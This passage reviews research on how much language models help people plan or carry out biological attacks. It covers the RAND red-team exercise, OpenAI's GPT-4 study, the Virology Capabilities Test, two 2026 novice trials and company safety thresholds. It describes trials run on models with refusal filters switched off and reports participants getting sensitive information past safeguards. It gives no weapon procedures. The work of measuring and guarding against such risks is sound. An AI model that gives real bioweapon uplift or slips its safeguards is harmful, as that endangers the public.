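The main objection is that a lack of knowledge is not what stops most attackers. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning it is hard to put into words. A trained biologist can see that cells are unhealthy, or keep a culture sterile for weeks, without being able to explain exactly how. Ho and Berg also report that, according to virologists, a suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed.

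Organisation is another obstacle. An attack may need several people with different skills to work together in secret for months, and Mouton and colleagues quote earlier research on how the need to avoid the police "severely hampers" such groups. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a book about expertise and organisation in weapons programmes.

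Ho and Berg think these objections are partly persuasive but not conclusive. Virologists don't seem to rank physical skill far above the other obstacles, and some tacit knowledge, such as working out why an experiment failed, isn't physical at all. Many people already have access to a laboratory, but they tend to have training, so a chatbot's ability to explain the basics matters less for them. The argument therefore needs evidence that models help trained people too.

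### The first comparisons, in 2024

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with other sources. To measure it, researchers usually compare the results of a group given a model and the internet with those of a group given only the internet.

Mouton and colleagues did this in 2023 with 12 teams of three researchers playing attackers. They wrote four scenarios and assigned three teams to each. One team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two chatbots, which RAND didn't name. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan. Specialists then gave each plan separate scores from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility.

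The researchers combined the two scores by multiplying them and taking the square root. This gives a lower result than a simple average when a plan is strong in one respect and very weak in the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its combined score was 2.37, whereas a simple average would have been 2.88.

Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to carry out. With only four teams in the internet-only group, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

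A team's makeup seemed to matter more than its access to a chatbot. Mouton and colleagues added two teams with little experience of biology or chatbots, whose plans came last and third from last of all 15. A team of chatbot experts got the highest score, but this was apparently because its members read the scientific literature carefully. Their plan also didn't go through the final round of discussion, which lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

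A week after RAND published its results, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger experiment with GPT-4 itself. OpenAI randomly assigned each of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university biology course to use the internet with or without GPT-4. They worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat.

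| Average gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, which may explain part of their larger gain. A year earlier, OpenAI's red team had found evidence that GPT-4 saved time. OpenAI found none in this study, although each task took only 20 to 30 minutes. A model adds less when attackers can already find information with a search engine, and OpenAI found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected. Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* reports that researchers at Georgetown University had reached a similar conclusion.

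Critics disputed OpenAI's statistics. A study that makes many comparisons will produce some impressive results by luck, so researchers often correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each one. Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that OpenAI's results would have been statistically significant without the correction. He also warned that both studies measured planning or access to information, so neither could show whether a model helps anyone make a weapon.

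### A test against virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, is a much closer test of the knowledge in the first premise than an olympiad is. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety developed its 322 questions with 57 expert virologists. The questions ask how to solve practical problems in virology experiments, and many include images. The developers tried to write questions that a web search wouldn't answer.

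The test's makers compared models with virologists who answered questions in their own specialities. AI Frontiers gives the share of these experts that each model outscored:

| Model | Share of experts outscored |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% |
| o1 | 89% |
| o3 | 95% |

All five are newer than the GPT-4 that took the USABO semifinal. The reference group here is working specialists, not high-school students.

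The experts averaged only 22.1%, even with internet access, partly because of how the test is marked. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a test-taker must identify every true one to earn the mark. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get the whole question right 22% of the time (0.74⁵). The experts also had 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues, which a virologist with a failed experiment would normally do.

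Ho and Berg consider this test much more informative about biological risk than earlier ones, many of which resemble science quizzes. But they doubt that a high score on multiple-choice questions shows a model would help an amateur, because no amateurs take part in the test.

### Novices at a screen and in a laboratory

In two studies published in February 2026, novices worked with models from mid-2025. One study gave them tasks on a computer, and the other had them work in a laboratory.

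In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of computer-based tasks, including the virology test. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternately with and without models. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, mostly did one long task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

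Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. But the models often did better alone than with a novice, so the participants weren't making full use of them. The study also bears on the fourth premise, because 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

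The sample was small, especially for the written questions, and participants knew whether they had access to a model. Some also found questions from two of the public tests posted in full online. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on one of those tests early and asked participants not to look up the answers to the other.

The laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Half could use language models and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff taught them safety but not technique. The models ran without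 the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial tested the third premise with that part of the fourth removed.

The main measure was success in three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the group without, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

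So few people finished that the main comparison could not reliably detect smaller effects. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, a real doubling of the odds of success would have produced a statistically significant result only about 36% of the time.

They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with no effect, but it makes a fourfold gain like the one on Zhang's computer tasks implausible. People with AI models also got further on tasks they didn't finish, and did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

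The two studies used models of the same generation, so most of the gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Over time, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

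The trial only partly supports the sceptics. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected for a task that depends on tacit skill. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and didn't require anyone to join the steps into one project. They caution against treating their result as a worst case, because models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

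### From exams to risk thresholds

By 2024 OpenAI was reporting dedicated biological tests in its safety documents. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes another trial with experts and novices, some of whom used a version of the model trained not to refuse. It also reports a score of 69% on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI graded long written answers about every stage of creating a biological threat. The gpt-oss models are open-weight, so anyone can download and retrain them, and the original safeguards might not survive retraining. OpenAI therefore also tested versions that it had retrained as an attacker might.

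When Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it switched on stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. These are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic took this step as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, though it had not concluded that it did. In July 2025, OpenAI likewise treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

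Outsiders have found it hard to check such judgements. Ho and Berg found that four of the eight AI companies they looked at had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk. Even Anthropic, which published the most, left out important details. In one trial, it set the threshold for significant extra risk at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold was 125%, but Anthropic didn't explain the scale, which would have to go above 100%. Ho and Berg add that companies have an incentive to test or report too little. Still, they thought Anthropic was largely right to take precautions, because the evidence couldn't rule out the danger.

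Others consider the companies too relaxed. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also published by RAND, argues that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. AI Frontiers objects that some companies set their thresholds so high that a real virologist might not meet them. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* falls between these critics and the sceptics, citing assessments that models are "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help.

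By 2026 most of the question-and-answer tests had become too easy for the best models. In April, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with biological filters switched off and found that both beat every expert score on its knowledge tests. Results were strong but less conclusive on longer tasks that the model had to carry out itself. Developers still use the virology test, sometimes in reduced form. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, covers only the 107 questions that can be answered without images, from a 279-question version of the test. Experts scored 21.1% on those 107 questions.

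Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with biologists who had doctorates. The objection that misuse also requires hands-on skill is weakest for this group. Their written plans for catastrophic scenarios scored an average of 0.64 with a model's help and 0.37 with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. Anthropic's graders judged none of the plans fully workable.
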